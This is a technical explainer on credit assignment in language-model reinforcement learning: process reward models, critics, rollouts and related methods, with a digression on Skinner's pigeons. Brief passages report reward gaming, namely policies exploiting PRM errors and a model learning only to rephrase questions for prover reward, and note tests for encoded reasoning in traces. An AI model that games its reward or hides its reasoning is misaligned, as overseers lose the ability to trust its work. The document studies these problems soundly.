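A phrase that has no effect on correctness can spread to every answer by chance. Suppose each round of training keeps 200 correct answers and the model learns to match them exactly. A useless phrase that starts in 5% of answers will become slightly more or less common each round by chance, and training does not push it back toward 5%. Population geneticists call this neutral drift. The probability that the phrase eventually appears in every answer equals its starting share, which is 5% here. When this happens, it takes about 390 rounds on average, and it would take longer if each round kept more answers.

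Useless text can also spread because the same parameters affect many contexts. Suppose checking helps on one problem in ten and makes no difference on the rest. Training reinforces checking on the problems where it helps, which also makes the model check more on the others. It may then verify even simple steps such as 2 + 2 = 4. The model could learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart, but outcome reward doesn't encourage this because the unnecessary checks don't change the reward.

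Finally, later text can come to depend on a habit. If a model has nearly always written a certain opening, training has adjusted everything it writes afterwards to follow that opening. The model might succeed 90% of the time with the opening and 80% without it. The opening then has a positive advantage, and reinforcing it is correct even if the words mean nothing. This makes deletion experiments hard to interpret. When the loan model had to answer immediately, its accuracy could have dropped because the reasoning was useful, or just because the situation was unfamiliar.

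Models can perform well even when their reasoning traces make no sense. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained small models from scratch on a formal solver's traces and solutions. Models trained on traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps before a right answer. These models learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show that outcome reward produces meaningless traces.

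### Strange and illegible text

Some reasoning traces contain gibberish. In *CWM*, it usually went with lower reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase again, especially on long software tasks, when some successful runs happened to contain it. The developers stopped the increase by discarding any run with a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and extremely improbable at that point (less than about one chance in 950,000).

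Accidental credit, where reward reinforces gibberish that did not help, would produce this pattern, but so would gibberish that did help. Koller found that language drifts specifically on new reasoning tasks, which is evidence that some odd text comes with something the model has learned. If accidental credit alone were responsible, the drift should also appear on familiar tasks.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes testing for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing the trace. If the model fails with the paraphrase, it was relying on the exact words, which might be a code or just a habit that later text depends on. Real gibberish is harder to test this way because it has no clear meaning to preserve. Another approach would be to remove the strange text and train the model briefly without it. A quick recovery would suggest the text was a habit, while a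 lasting loss would suggest it helped the model reach its answers. For now, accidental credit plausibly explains some illegible text, but probably not all of it.

### Superstition in pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct ritual. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their head and body like a pendulum. Skinner's explanation was that a bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does it more often, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. After the feedings ended, one bird that had learned a hopping step hopped more than 10,000 times before it stopped.

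Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four birds and recorded what each was doing at every second. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or moved about. Later in the interval, each switched to one activity and kept it up until the food came. For all four, this activity eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening.

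Coincidence doesn't explain the pecking. In the first few sessions, three of the birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing this when the food arrived. If food strengthened whatever it happened to follow, this behavior should have grown stronger, but it abruptly gave way to pecking. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls this a direct contradiction of Skinner's account. Pigeons peck at food, and they seem to start pecking when they expect to be fed.

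Coincidence doesn't explain the earlier activities either, since they rarely occurred close to the food. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were activities of this earlier type. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran eight experiments to resolve the disagreement. According to Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), they interpreted the circling they saw as part of the pigeon's natural feeding behaviour. Skinner was unmoved and wrote in *Upon Further Reflection*, "I am quite sure of my original observation". The rituals are real, but accidental reinforcement explains them only partly at best.

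What a language model learns from random rewards also depends on its existing tendencies. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo-2-7B from slightly different stages of its original training and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. On arithmetic problems, the later version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points and the earlier one 2.9, though individual runs varied widely. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so they can't explain the difference.

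Animals can briefly learn movements that did not earn the reward, as the extra movements of Tang's mice showed. Those movements faded because only the target movement reliably brought dopamine. In Skinner's cage, no movement affected when food arrived, so the birds had no better movement to learn.

A decaying trace can still credit actions that did not help, but it limits how far back that credit extends. A 1-second trace leaves almost no credit for anything a pigeon did five seconds or more before the food, which covers most of the 15-second interval. But Skinner's birds repeated their rituals five or six times per interval, so one repetition usually fell within the last three seconds and got some credit.

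Prediction errors also limit how much credit a useless step gains. When a bird has learned to expect food every 15 seconds, the food triggers little dopamine and the ritual gains little more credit. The ritual isn't penalised either, so a harmless one can persist, much like a useless phrase in a reasoning trace. Uniform outcome credit can reinforce such phrases anywhere in a trace. But a trainer can compare many answers to the same problem, including some without the phrase, whereas a pigeon can't repeat the same 15 seconds without the ritual.

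## Does a process reward model judge a step or predict success?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning trace, usually a line or a paragraph. A trainer can use the scores to give some steps more credit than others, or to pick the best of several finished solutions. But researchers use the name for models that measure any of three things: whether a step is correct, how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

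Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of finding the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰. The easy way is to use the fact that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four (7, 9, 3, 1), so the answer is 1. In one attempt, the model writes "7¹⁰ = 282,475,249" and starts multiplying its way up to 7¹⁰⁰. The equation is true, but 7¹⁰⁰ has 85 digits and the model will probably make a mistake, so its chance of success falls to 0.2. In another attempt, it writes "7⁴ = 2,407". The correct value is 2,401, but the model reliably catches this kind of mistake a few lines later, so its chance stays at 0.6.

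| Step | Correctness | Chance of success after the step | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation, hopeless plan | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| False equation, soon repaired | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The chance of success is a value, V(s′), where s′ is the text up to and including the step. The change in that chance is V(s′) − V(s), where s is the text before the step. This change is a TD error, because no reward arrives before the final answer and there is no discount. It is also the step's advantage, because adding a given step to the text is deterministic. Correctness works like a separate reward for valid mathematics, rather than a value or a TD error. It agrees with the other two scores only when valid steps lead to right answers.

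### Marking each line

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition mathematics problems. They labelled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise, and they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions.

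The PRM is a language model that reads the problem and the steps so far, then predicts the label of the latest step. Training maximises

Σₜ log p(labelₜ | problem, step₁…stepₜ)

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08.

These labels mix correctness with progress, but the scoring that worked best treated neutral steps as positive, so a valid step that leads nowhere passes. Other projects have used different criteria. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a logical step counts as good even if it goes in the wrong direction. In *AutoPRM* (2024), the errors that annotators marked included any step that had to be revised to reach the right answer, so a true dead end would fail.

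Lightman and colleagues' PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, picking from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, with the large PRM replacing human markers. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But the team never used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results show that correctness scores are good for choosing between solutions, but not whether they are good for assigning credit.

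### Finishing the solution many times

Human marking is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with a second language model, the completer, which starts from a given step and finishes the solution N times. If aⱼ is the answer from the j-th attempt and a* is the right one, they get two possible labels:

soft label = (number of attempts with aⱼ = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if any aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

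The PRM then learns to predict the label from the text so far. The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes training directly on these estimates. Wang and colleagues mostly used the hard label, with N = 8, because it fitted a standard training pipeline.

The hard label is lenient because a single success in eight attempts is enough for a label of 1. After the hopeless plan, each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Even a step that leaves only a 5% chance gets a label of 1 about a third of the time. The hard label therefore indicates whether the completer can still recover, and it becomes more lenient with more attempts.

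That may explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who marked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four attempts, but agreement fell as the number of attempts grew. The steps came from school-level problems, which are short and have few dead ends, so this was an easy test of whether success and correctness coincide.

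Wang and colleagues also used the scores to train models, giving a reward at the end of every step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training the same model with a learned outcome score raised it to 31.3%, so the step scores accounted for less than half of the gain.

### Subtracting the starting position

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reported that automatically labelled PRMs had so far beaten outcome scores by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. They attributed the small gain to these PRMs estimating the chance of success, which mixes the quality of a step with how likely the model was to succeed before taking it. If the model's chance of success is 0.6 and it merely restates the question, the restatement scores 0.6.

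Their remedy is to reward progress, the change in the chance of success, which is the step's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

The training data comes from sampling complete solutions, then finishing each one several times from every step to estimate the chance of success from that step. When few attempts were available, it was better to cover more solutions, but with more attempts it was better to make each estimate more accurate.

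Measuring progress requires more accurate estimates than measuring success, because progress is the difference between two estimates and contains the noise of both. When the chance of success is near 0.6, the soft label from eight attempts is typically off by 0.17, which is accurate enough to distinguish 0.6 from 0.1. But if a step raises the chance by 0.05, reducing the typical error in the difference to 0.05 takes about 190 attempts from before the step and another 190 from after it.

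### What each score would reinforce

If a trainer rewarded each step according to its own correctness score, the model would write more lines like the 7¹⁰ equation and fewer like the false one. It would learn to calculate carefully, but not to avoid plans that have no hope of reaching the answer.

Scoring steps by estimated success favours the false equation. If the baseline is the average score of the two steps, 0.4, the plan gets −0.2 and the false equation gets +0.2, even though the equation didn't improve the chance of success, which was already higher when it appeared. Scoring by progress gives the plan −0.4 and the false equation 0. Plain outcome reward gives these same values when averaged over enough attempts, so if the estimates are good, progress scores approximate these values with less noise from later steps.

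A progress score can still reward bad reasoning. Suppose the model writes that 7¹⁰⁰ must end in 1 because 100 is even. The reason is wrong (7² ends in 9), but the answer is right, so the model's chance of success jumps to nearly 1. The step earns about +0.4 for progress and 0 for correctness. A trainer who wants reasoning that people can check has reason to prefer the correctness score here, even though it is worse at steering the model away from the 85-digit multiplication.

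### Whose chance of success?

A step that gives 7⁴ as 2,407 is wrong regardless of who continues the solution, even if a marker misses the mistake. The chance of success, however, depends on who finishes, since a strong mathematician would abandon the long multiplication at once and still get the answer. Zhang makes the general point that each choice of continuation defines a different quantity, and treats PRM scores as proxies until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

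Wang and colleagues found that larger completers, and completers that had seen the questions in training, produced labels closer to human ones. Their PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting as the model generating the solutions improved. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions solved 37.3% of competition problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 41.1% with the PRM and 42.3% with majority voting. They suspected that the PRM was too weak for the improved model.

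Setlur and colleagues exploit this dependence. They argue that measuring progress under the model's own policy adds nothing on average, since outcome reward already leads to the same update. They therefore measure it under a different policy, the prover, and credit each step with

Q(s, a) under the model's own policy + α × A(s, a) under the prover

where α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. A useful prover has to succeed noticeably more often after good steps than after bad ones. One way to build a prover is to let the model try K times and keep a correct answer if it finds one, which turns a chance of p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table applies this to a bad step on an easier problem and on a harder one.

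| Prover | Easier problem | Change | Harder problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 to 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.06 to 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Best of 4 | 0.97 to 0.59 | −0.38 | 0.22 to 0.08 | −0.14 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 to 1.00 | −0.001 | 0.86 to 0.48 | −0.39 |

On the easier problem, the strongest prover almost always succeeds even after the bad step, so its success rate doesn't reveal that the step was bad. On the harder problem, a single attempt almost always fails, and the strongest prover is the most informative. In experiments with Google's Gemma models on competition problems, a best-of-4 prover guided search better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with a strong prover's success estimates, without subtracting the estimate for the starting position, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem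 after any rephrasing, so every rephrasing scored well.

Progress scores did much better. In reinforcement learning, they raised the accuracy of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by 11% and 15%. These gains were over 7% larger than with outcome rewards, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon outperformed it. A prover therefore only needs to respond differently to the model's good and bad steps, and the model doesn't have to imitate it.

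*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's individual actions are often not clearly right or wrong, so trainers have to estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes. Opening a file, for example, is neither true nor false. Estimating success is also harder for agents, because finishing a run several times from the same point requires restoring the files, web pages and other surroundings as well as the text. Zhang adds that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't exactly restore even the model's internal state.

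### Rollout labels against judged labels

If success and correctness are different quantities, labels for one should make poor training data for the other. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that PRMs trained on rollout labels did worse than PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. Rollout labels come from having a model finish the solution many times. The team attributed the gap to noise and to the finishing model, which can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

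The team then kept only the samples on which the rollouts and the judge agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on this subset clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

The main test was ProcessBench, which measures correctness by how well a PRM finds the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM that predicted success perfectly would miss the error in 7⁴ = 2,407, because the chance of success doesn't fall at that step. When the team used the PRMs to pick the best of several solutions, where only the final answer counts, the three sets of labels gave nearly the same results. So rollouts are a poor way to label correctness, but the study is much weaker evidence that they predict success poorly.

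*SCAN* (2025) describes training a PRM on judged labels as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. The resulting PRM misses the errors that the judge overlooks, which matters most for problems that the judge can't solve. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mentions the alternative of training step checkers with formal verification tools, which suits steps that can be stated formally.

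### Learning step scores from final answers alone

A trainer can also get step scores without markers, judges or rollouts. In *AutoPSV* (2024), a model reads each solution and predicts after every step whether the final answer will be right. Training minimises the squared error

Σₜ (f(problem, step₁…stepₜ) − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prediction that minimises this error is the average outcome of all solutions that begin in the same way, which is the value. It is the Monte Carlo method from the first section, with a language model in place of a table of states. (Uesato's team had trained a similar predictor in 2022.)

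The method then converts these predictions into step labels by marking a step as an error if the predicted chance of success falls by more than a set proportion. It also treats every step after the first error as wrong. The labels are therefore TD errors with a cut-off, although they look like judgements of correctness. With a threshold of 50%, the method would mark the true equation about 7¹⁰ as the first error, because the chance of success falls by two thirds, and would pass the false equation.

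Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tried to learn actual correctness from final answers. They criticise two common approaches. Averaging the step scores spreads credit evenly, whichever step was at fault, while rollouts make a step's score depend on what comes after it. Their own rule is that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. The PRM gives each point in the solution a probability pₜ that an error has already occurred, and combines these into a prediction that the final answer is wrong:

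P = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The formula gives more weight to the points that look worst, which have the highest probabilities, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. If the four steps of a solution have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.5. The formula gives 0.65 with α at 1 and 0.89 with α at 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.9.

Taking the maximum failed because the last point in a solution contains all the earlier text, so the PRM learned to judge only the finished solution and gave every earlier point the same trivial score. With the softer weights, the score at every point gets some training. The PRM learns to give low scores to opening steps that often appear in correct solutions, and high scores remain where wrong solutions diverge from correct ones.

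Jia, Fang and colleagues trained PRMs on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only the final answers, and tested them on ProcessBench. The scores combine accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy at locating errors in wrong ones. These are for PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test problems | Rollout labels | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| School-level (GSM8K) | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Competition (MATH) | 31.1 | 48.7 |
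| OlympiadBench | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.1 | 19.9 |

The MATH figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because the team chose α on those problems. Some other outcome-based methods did better on the two hardest sets. Scores in the column for rollout labels fall steeply, as we would expect if success and correctness agree less often on harder problems, though unfamiliar problems would also lower the scores. When the PRMs picked the best of several solutions, the weakest-link version again led only slightly, averaging 55.2% against 53.8%.

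The weakest-link rule can in principle avoid penalizing the true equation about 7¹⁰, because a later slip in the multiplication explains the wrong answer. It has more trouble with the false equation 7⁴ = 2,407, because if the model repairs the mistake and answers correctly, training treats the whole solution as sound, including the false line. The paper suggests an adaptation for solutions that backtrack. Solutions that reach the right answer by luck cause the same problem. In another experiment, each solution's label came from human step labels instead of its final answer, and the method performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that labeling solutions by their final answers causes more error than the method's way of locating mistakes.

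*ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a learned step scorer. It collects correct solutions to a problem from several models and has GPT-5.2 extract the intermediate conclusions they share. The rules then check which of these conclusions a new solution reaches. For 7¹⁰⁰, one such conclusion would probably be that the last digits repeat every four powers. Neither of the two example steps would earn any credit. In tests on four models, correct solutions covered 17 to 34 percentage points more of the shared conclusions than wrong ones. A correct but unusual solution might miss most of them, so one version of the reward gives full marks to any right answer and counts conclusions only when the answer is wrong.

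### Does a learner need feedback on every step?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared how much data a learner needs when it sees the reward for every step with how much it needs when it sees only the total. In their setting, an existing policy has already produced n trajectories of H steps each. The learner has a set F of candidate functions that assign a reward to each step, and it picks the candidate r̂ whose totals best fit the observed ones by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

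|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) √(C log(|F|/δ) / n)

J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and J_r̂(π) is its expected reward according to the learned function. The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which π takes any action in any state more often than the old policy did. Learners that see every step's reward also need data in proportion to C, so learning from outcome feedback needs no more data, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can be large, since under this bound trajectories ten times as long may need a thousand times as much data for the same accuracy.

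The theorem assumes that the trajectories are independent and collected in advance, that F contains the true reward function, that C is finite, and that a state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The proof depends heavily on states that many trajectories share. A learned function could overrate the early steps of a trajectory and underrate the late ones by the same amount, leaving the total right. But when many trajectories pass through the same state, the same ending follows different beginnings, so errors that cancel in one trajectory show up in the total of another.

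A language model's state is its whole text so far, so two different beginnings never reach the same state, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the old policy chooses at random between two options 20 times and the new policy always takes the first. C is 2 if the state records only the number of choices made so far, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if it records every earlier choice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on preferences between responses. The result also concerns only how well a learner can rank policies by total reward, and doesn't guarantee that the learned function will locate a false line. If the total depends only on the final answer, it may contain no information about false lines that the model repaired.

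A second theorem shows that a learner can maximise total advantage along a trajectory instead of the outcome reward and still end up with the best policy for that reward, apart from errors in estimation and optimisation. This holds for advantages measured under any fixed policy μ, because their expected total equals J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) is a constant. Success estimates have no such guarantee, and the paper proves that maximising their total can produce a policy that falls short of the maximum reward by at least a third.

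For example, suppose a problem takes two steps. μ uses method X, which succeeds 60% of the time whatever the second step is. Method Y always succeeds if the right second step follows, but μ never takes that step.

| Solution | Total of success estimates | Total progress | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then anything | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| Y, then the right step | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = +0.4 | 1 |

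Adding up success estimates favours X, and adding up progress correctly favours Y.

This supports Setlur and colleagues' choice of progress, but it doesn't explain their gains. If each step received credit for all the progress from that point on, the prover's intermediate estimates would cancel, as they do in a sum of TD errors, leaving the final reward minus the prover's estimate before the step. On average, this gives the same update as outcome reward with a different baseline. Their formula instead credits each step only with its own progress, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the table, that rule gives the opening of method Y a score of −0.6, because the prover can't finish the method. A model trained this way could learn to avoid the better method unless the outcome term in the formula outweighs the prover's score.

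## Do step-level critics work for language models, and do they resemble dopamine?

To credit a step for changing the chance of success, a trainer has to estimate that chance at every point in the trace, which a critic can do. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO has largely replaced for reasoning models, trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the final reward at every token. PPO turns these predictions into TD errors and uses Schulman's advantage estimator to combine them, with λ setting how far back each error reaches.

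### What λ does in a long answer

Suppose a model writes a correct solution of 2,000 tokens. The critic forecasts a 0.25 chance of success until token 500, where the model picks the right method and the forecast jumps to 0.75. It stays there until the checking program marks the answer correct. There are two TD errors, +0.5 at token 500 and +0.25 at token 2,000. With no discounting, the tokens get this credit:

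| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 490 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With λ at 1, everything up to the decisive choice gets a credit of 0.75, the same as in outcome-only training with a baseline of 0.25. The critic reduces the credit only for what follows. With λ at 0.95, the credit is concentrated around the two points where the forecast changed.

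A low λ works well only if the critic is accurate. If the critic's forecast stays at 0.25 throughout, even after the decisive choice at token 500, the only TD error is +0.75 at the end. With λ at 0.95, this error shrinks to 0.6% of its size over 100 tokens, so the decisive choice gets almost no credit, whereas with λ at 1 it gets the full 0.75.

### Why early critics did badly

A critic has to learn from the same single reward as the policy. If its training also uses a λ below 1, the reward's influence fades on the way back to the early tokens, and the critic's forecasts there are trained mostly on later forecasts, which are also wrong at first. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists this decay and poor starting values among the problems that later versions of PPO tried to fix. The critic often started as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and misjudged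 unfinished ones.

Half-finished reasoning is also hard to judge. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, Patel summarised DeepSeek's view that the range of possible reasoning traces may be too wide for a model to learn the value of each partial trace (*Ilya Sutskever*). A model writing code may also follow a wrong idea and then turn back, so a bad start doesn't always lead to a bad result.

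A critic can predict outcomes fairly well and still be useless for assigning credit. It may only be estimating how hard each problem is, and the average score of a group of answers to the same problem already contains that information. Assigning credit within an answer requires telling a good next step from a bad one. The 2024 paper that introduced the VinePPO method found that PPO's critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

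According to Yang and colleagues, a full-sized critic also doubles the memory needed for training, whereas sampling more answers to the same problem is easy. GRPO in effect uses computing power on extra answers instead of on a critic.

### Fresh rollouts and better-prepared critics

VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. A language model can restart from an earlier point when given the text up to there, so VinePPO samples several endings from intermediate points and averages their results. It uses these rollouts during training to compute advantages, whereas Math-Shepherd used similar ones to label training data for a PRM. The estimates are unbiased but take a lot of computation. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed 100 hours of processor time to compute such values for 30 competition problems, with at most 40 points per trace. Cutting the rollouts short saved time but lost many that would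 have reached the right answer.

TEMPO, another method in the survey, estimates some of these values from answers already sampled, by finding those in a group that begin with the same words. If four of eight answers share an opening and three of those four succeed, the value after that opening is about 0.75. This works only until the answers diverge, which happens early in long answers.

VAPO (2025) kept the critic but trained it on the policy's answers before using its forecasts to change the policy. It set λ to 1 for the critic's training, so that the final reward reached early tokens at full strength, and moved the policy's λ closer to 1 for longer answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 with VAPO, about ten points more than with DAPO, which has no critic. VAPO also changed the clipping and sampling, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the critic.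 Still, Yang and colleagues count VAPO as a case where a learned value function clearly helps on long traces.

### Forecasting with the answer in hand

During training, the trainer usually knows the right answer, and a model that sees it can judge its own attempt better. Self-distillation uses this to make the model its own teacher. After the model finishes an attempt, the trainer adds the answer or other feedback to the prompt and has the model score the same tokens again. Each token's evidence ratio is

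b = probability of the token with the answer shown ÷ probability without it

and its credit is log b. For the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰, the model might give the opening "The last digits repeat" a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.6 once it knows that the answer is 1. The ratio is 3, so the opening gets positive credit.

Li and colleagues use the same ratios in OPPO to keep a running forecast of success:

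new odds of success = old odds × b

If the forecast before the opening is 0.25, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives even odds, so the forecast rises to 0.5 and the opening gets a credit of 0.25. If the same ratio came late in an answer, when the forecast was already 0.97, the credit would be only 0.02. Plain self-distillation would give the two tokens equal credit. OPPO takes its starting forecast from the group's success rate. It needs one more pass of the model over each finished answer, but no critic or extra rollouts.

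OPPO's forecast is approximate. Bayes' rule compares a token's probability in successful continuations with its probability in failed ones. OPPO replaces the probability in failed continuations with the token's ordinary probability, which also reflects successful ones. If the two scores in the example were exact, the forecast should rise to 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the substitution halves the credit for the opening.

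Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems with each of three methods. On AIME 2024, the model scored 46.4% with GRPO, 48.2% with a self-distillation method called SDPO, and 49.5% with OPPO. On MATH-500 answers of more than 1,024 tokens, it scored 52.0% with GRPO and 62.8% with OPPO, but on the shortest answers the two were less than a point apart. When a 32-billion-parameter model scored the tokens instead, OPPO's AIME score rose to 51.3%, but some of that gain comes from learning from a stronger model.

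OPPO works only because it overrides the sign of its own credit. Knowing the answer makes some tokens more likely for superficial reasons, such as stating the answer early, and these tokens would earn positive credit even in a wrong solution. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the size of each change in the forecast, make it positive for every token in a correct answer and negative for every token in a wrong one, and then rescale across the group. Without this override, the AIME score fell to 43.0%, below GRPO's, and the reward declined after about 150 updates. With it, however, a mistake that lowers the forecast can earn more credit than a harmless step if the final answer is correct.

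### Dividing up the reward afterwards

Ielanskyi and colleagues' method, RREDCoT, divides the final reward among the parts of a finished trace. It works like this:

1. The trainer cuts the trace into segments at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbours in which the model had little choice about what to write.
2. After each segment, the trainer measures how probable the model finds the correct answer if it has to answer at once, and how probable it finds a reference solution.
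3. Each segment gets a share of the reward in proportion to how much it raised these probabilities.

This requires no further text generation. But the second measure can undervalue a good approach that differs from the reference, because that approach may make the reference solution less likely.

After 500 updates on answers of up to 25,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with RREDCoT and 85.0% when trained with GRPO. RREDCoT did slightly worse on AIME 2025 (58.3% against 60.0%) and slightly better on AIME 2026 (47.5% against 44.2%). Each competition has 30 problems and the model answered each one eight times, so the largest of these differences is 14 answers out of 240. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO, which could have made 750 to 1,000 updates with the same amount. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RREDCoT scores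 higher when both methods use equal computing power.

Li's and Ielanskyi's teams started from the same model, but it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 before any training in Ielanskyi's tests and 46.4% after GRPO in Li's. Answer limits and scoring methods can evidently affect scores more than credit assignment does, so gains are comparable only within a study.

### Rewriting the first mistake

In InT, by Yang, Bai and colleagues, a model compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. The trainers discard replacements that reveal the final answer. Before ordinary reinforcement learning, they train the model to imitate its original steps up to the error, followed by the replacement. The method relies on the fact that checking a step against a known solution is easier than solving the problem.

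To see whether the replacements help, Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 hard problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They had it finish each trace 32 times from different points:

| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After a replacement, written without a reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
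| After a replacement, written with one | 1.56% | 80 |

The first two rows show why ordinary credit assignment fails here. The wrong step barely lowered the chance of success, because the model would almost certainly have failed anyway, so even a perfect critic for this model would give the step an advantage close to zero. The replacement raised the success rate 22-fold, but the model would rarely have found it by sampling. InT therefore supplies a better step, which a score cannot do.

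After InT and reinforcement learning, the model scored about 14 percentage points higher than the original model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems. That gain therefore includes the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A forecast is not a cause

Zhang surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, first in April 2026 and then in a revision covering work up to July. The papers cover methods ranging from token-level values to dividing credit among several agents. Zhang's caution about PRM scores also applies to critics, judges and probability ratios, which should be treated as predictions of success, not measures of a step's causal effect, until someone checks them against an intervention. To do this, researchers restore the exact situation before a step, take the step in some runs and a stated alternative in others, continue all the runs by the same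 rules, and compare the average results.

The InT experiment is close to such a comparison, and it shows why we have to state which alternative a step is being compared with. The mistake was almost no worse than what the model would usually have written, but it was 1.5 percentage points worse than the replacement.

A perfectly accurate critic would assign causal credit to the steps in a reasoning trace, relative to the model's usual alternatives, because the text contains everything that affects the continuation and the model picks each token at random. A real critic generalises from other traces, so its estimates can confuse symptoms with causes. If a model mostly writes "wait" when it is struggling, the critic may lower its forecast of success at that word and penalise a check that could have corrected the answer.

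Even unlimited logs may not be enough to train a good critic for an agent. Suppose the logs always look the same before the agent chooses between tools A and B, a hidden condition of the server determines its choice, and every run succeeds. A might always work while B works only under the condition in which the agent used it, or the reverse might be true. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no critic trained on them could tell which tool is better. The trainer would have to restore the server's condition and try the other tool.

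### DeepSeek's objections and longer tasks

DeepSeek's original report on R1, from January 2025, lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, because models labelled steps unreliably and people couldn't label enough of them. The team also argued that a policy trained against a learned PRM will inevitably exploit its errors, and that retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the process. PRMs were still good at choosing among finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

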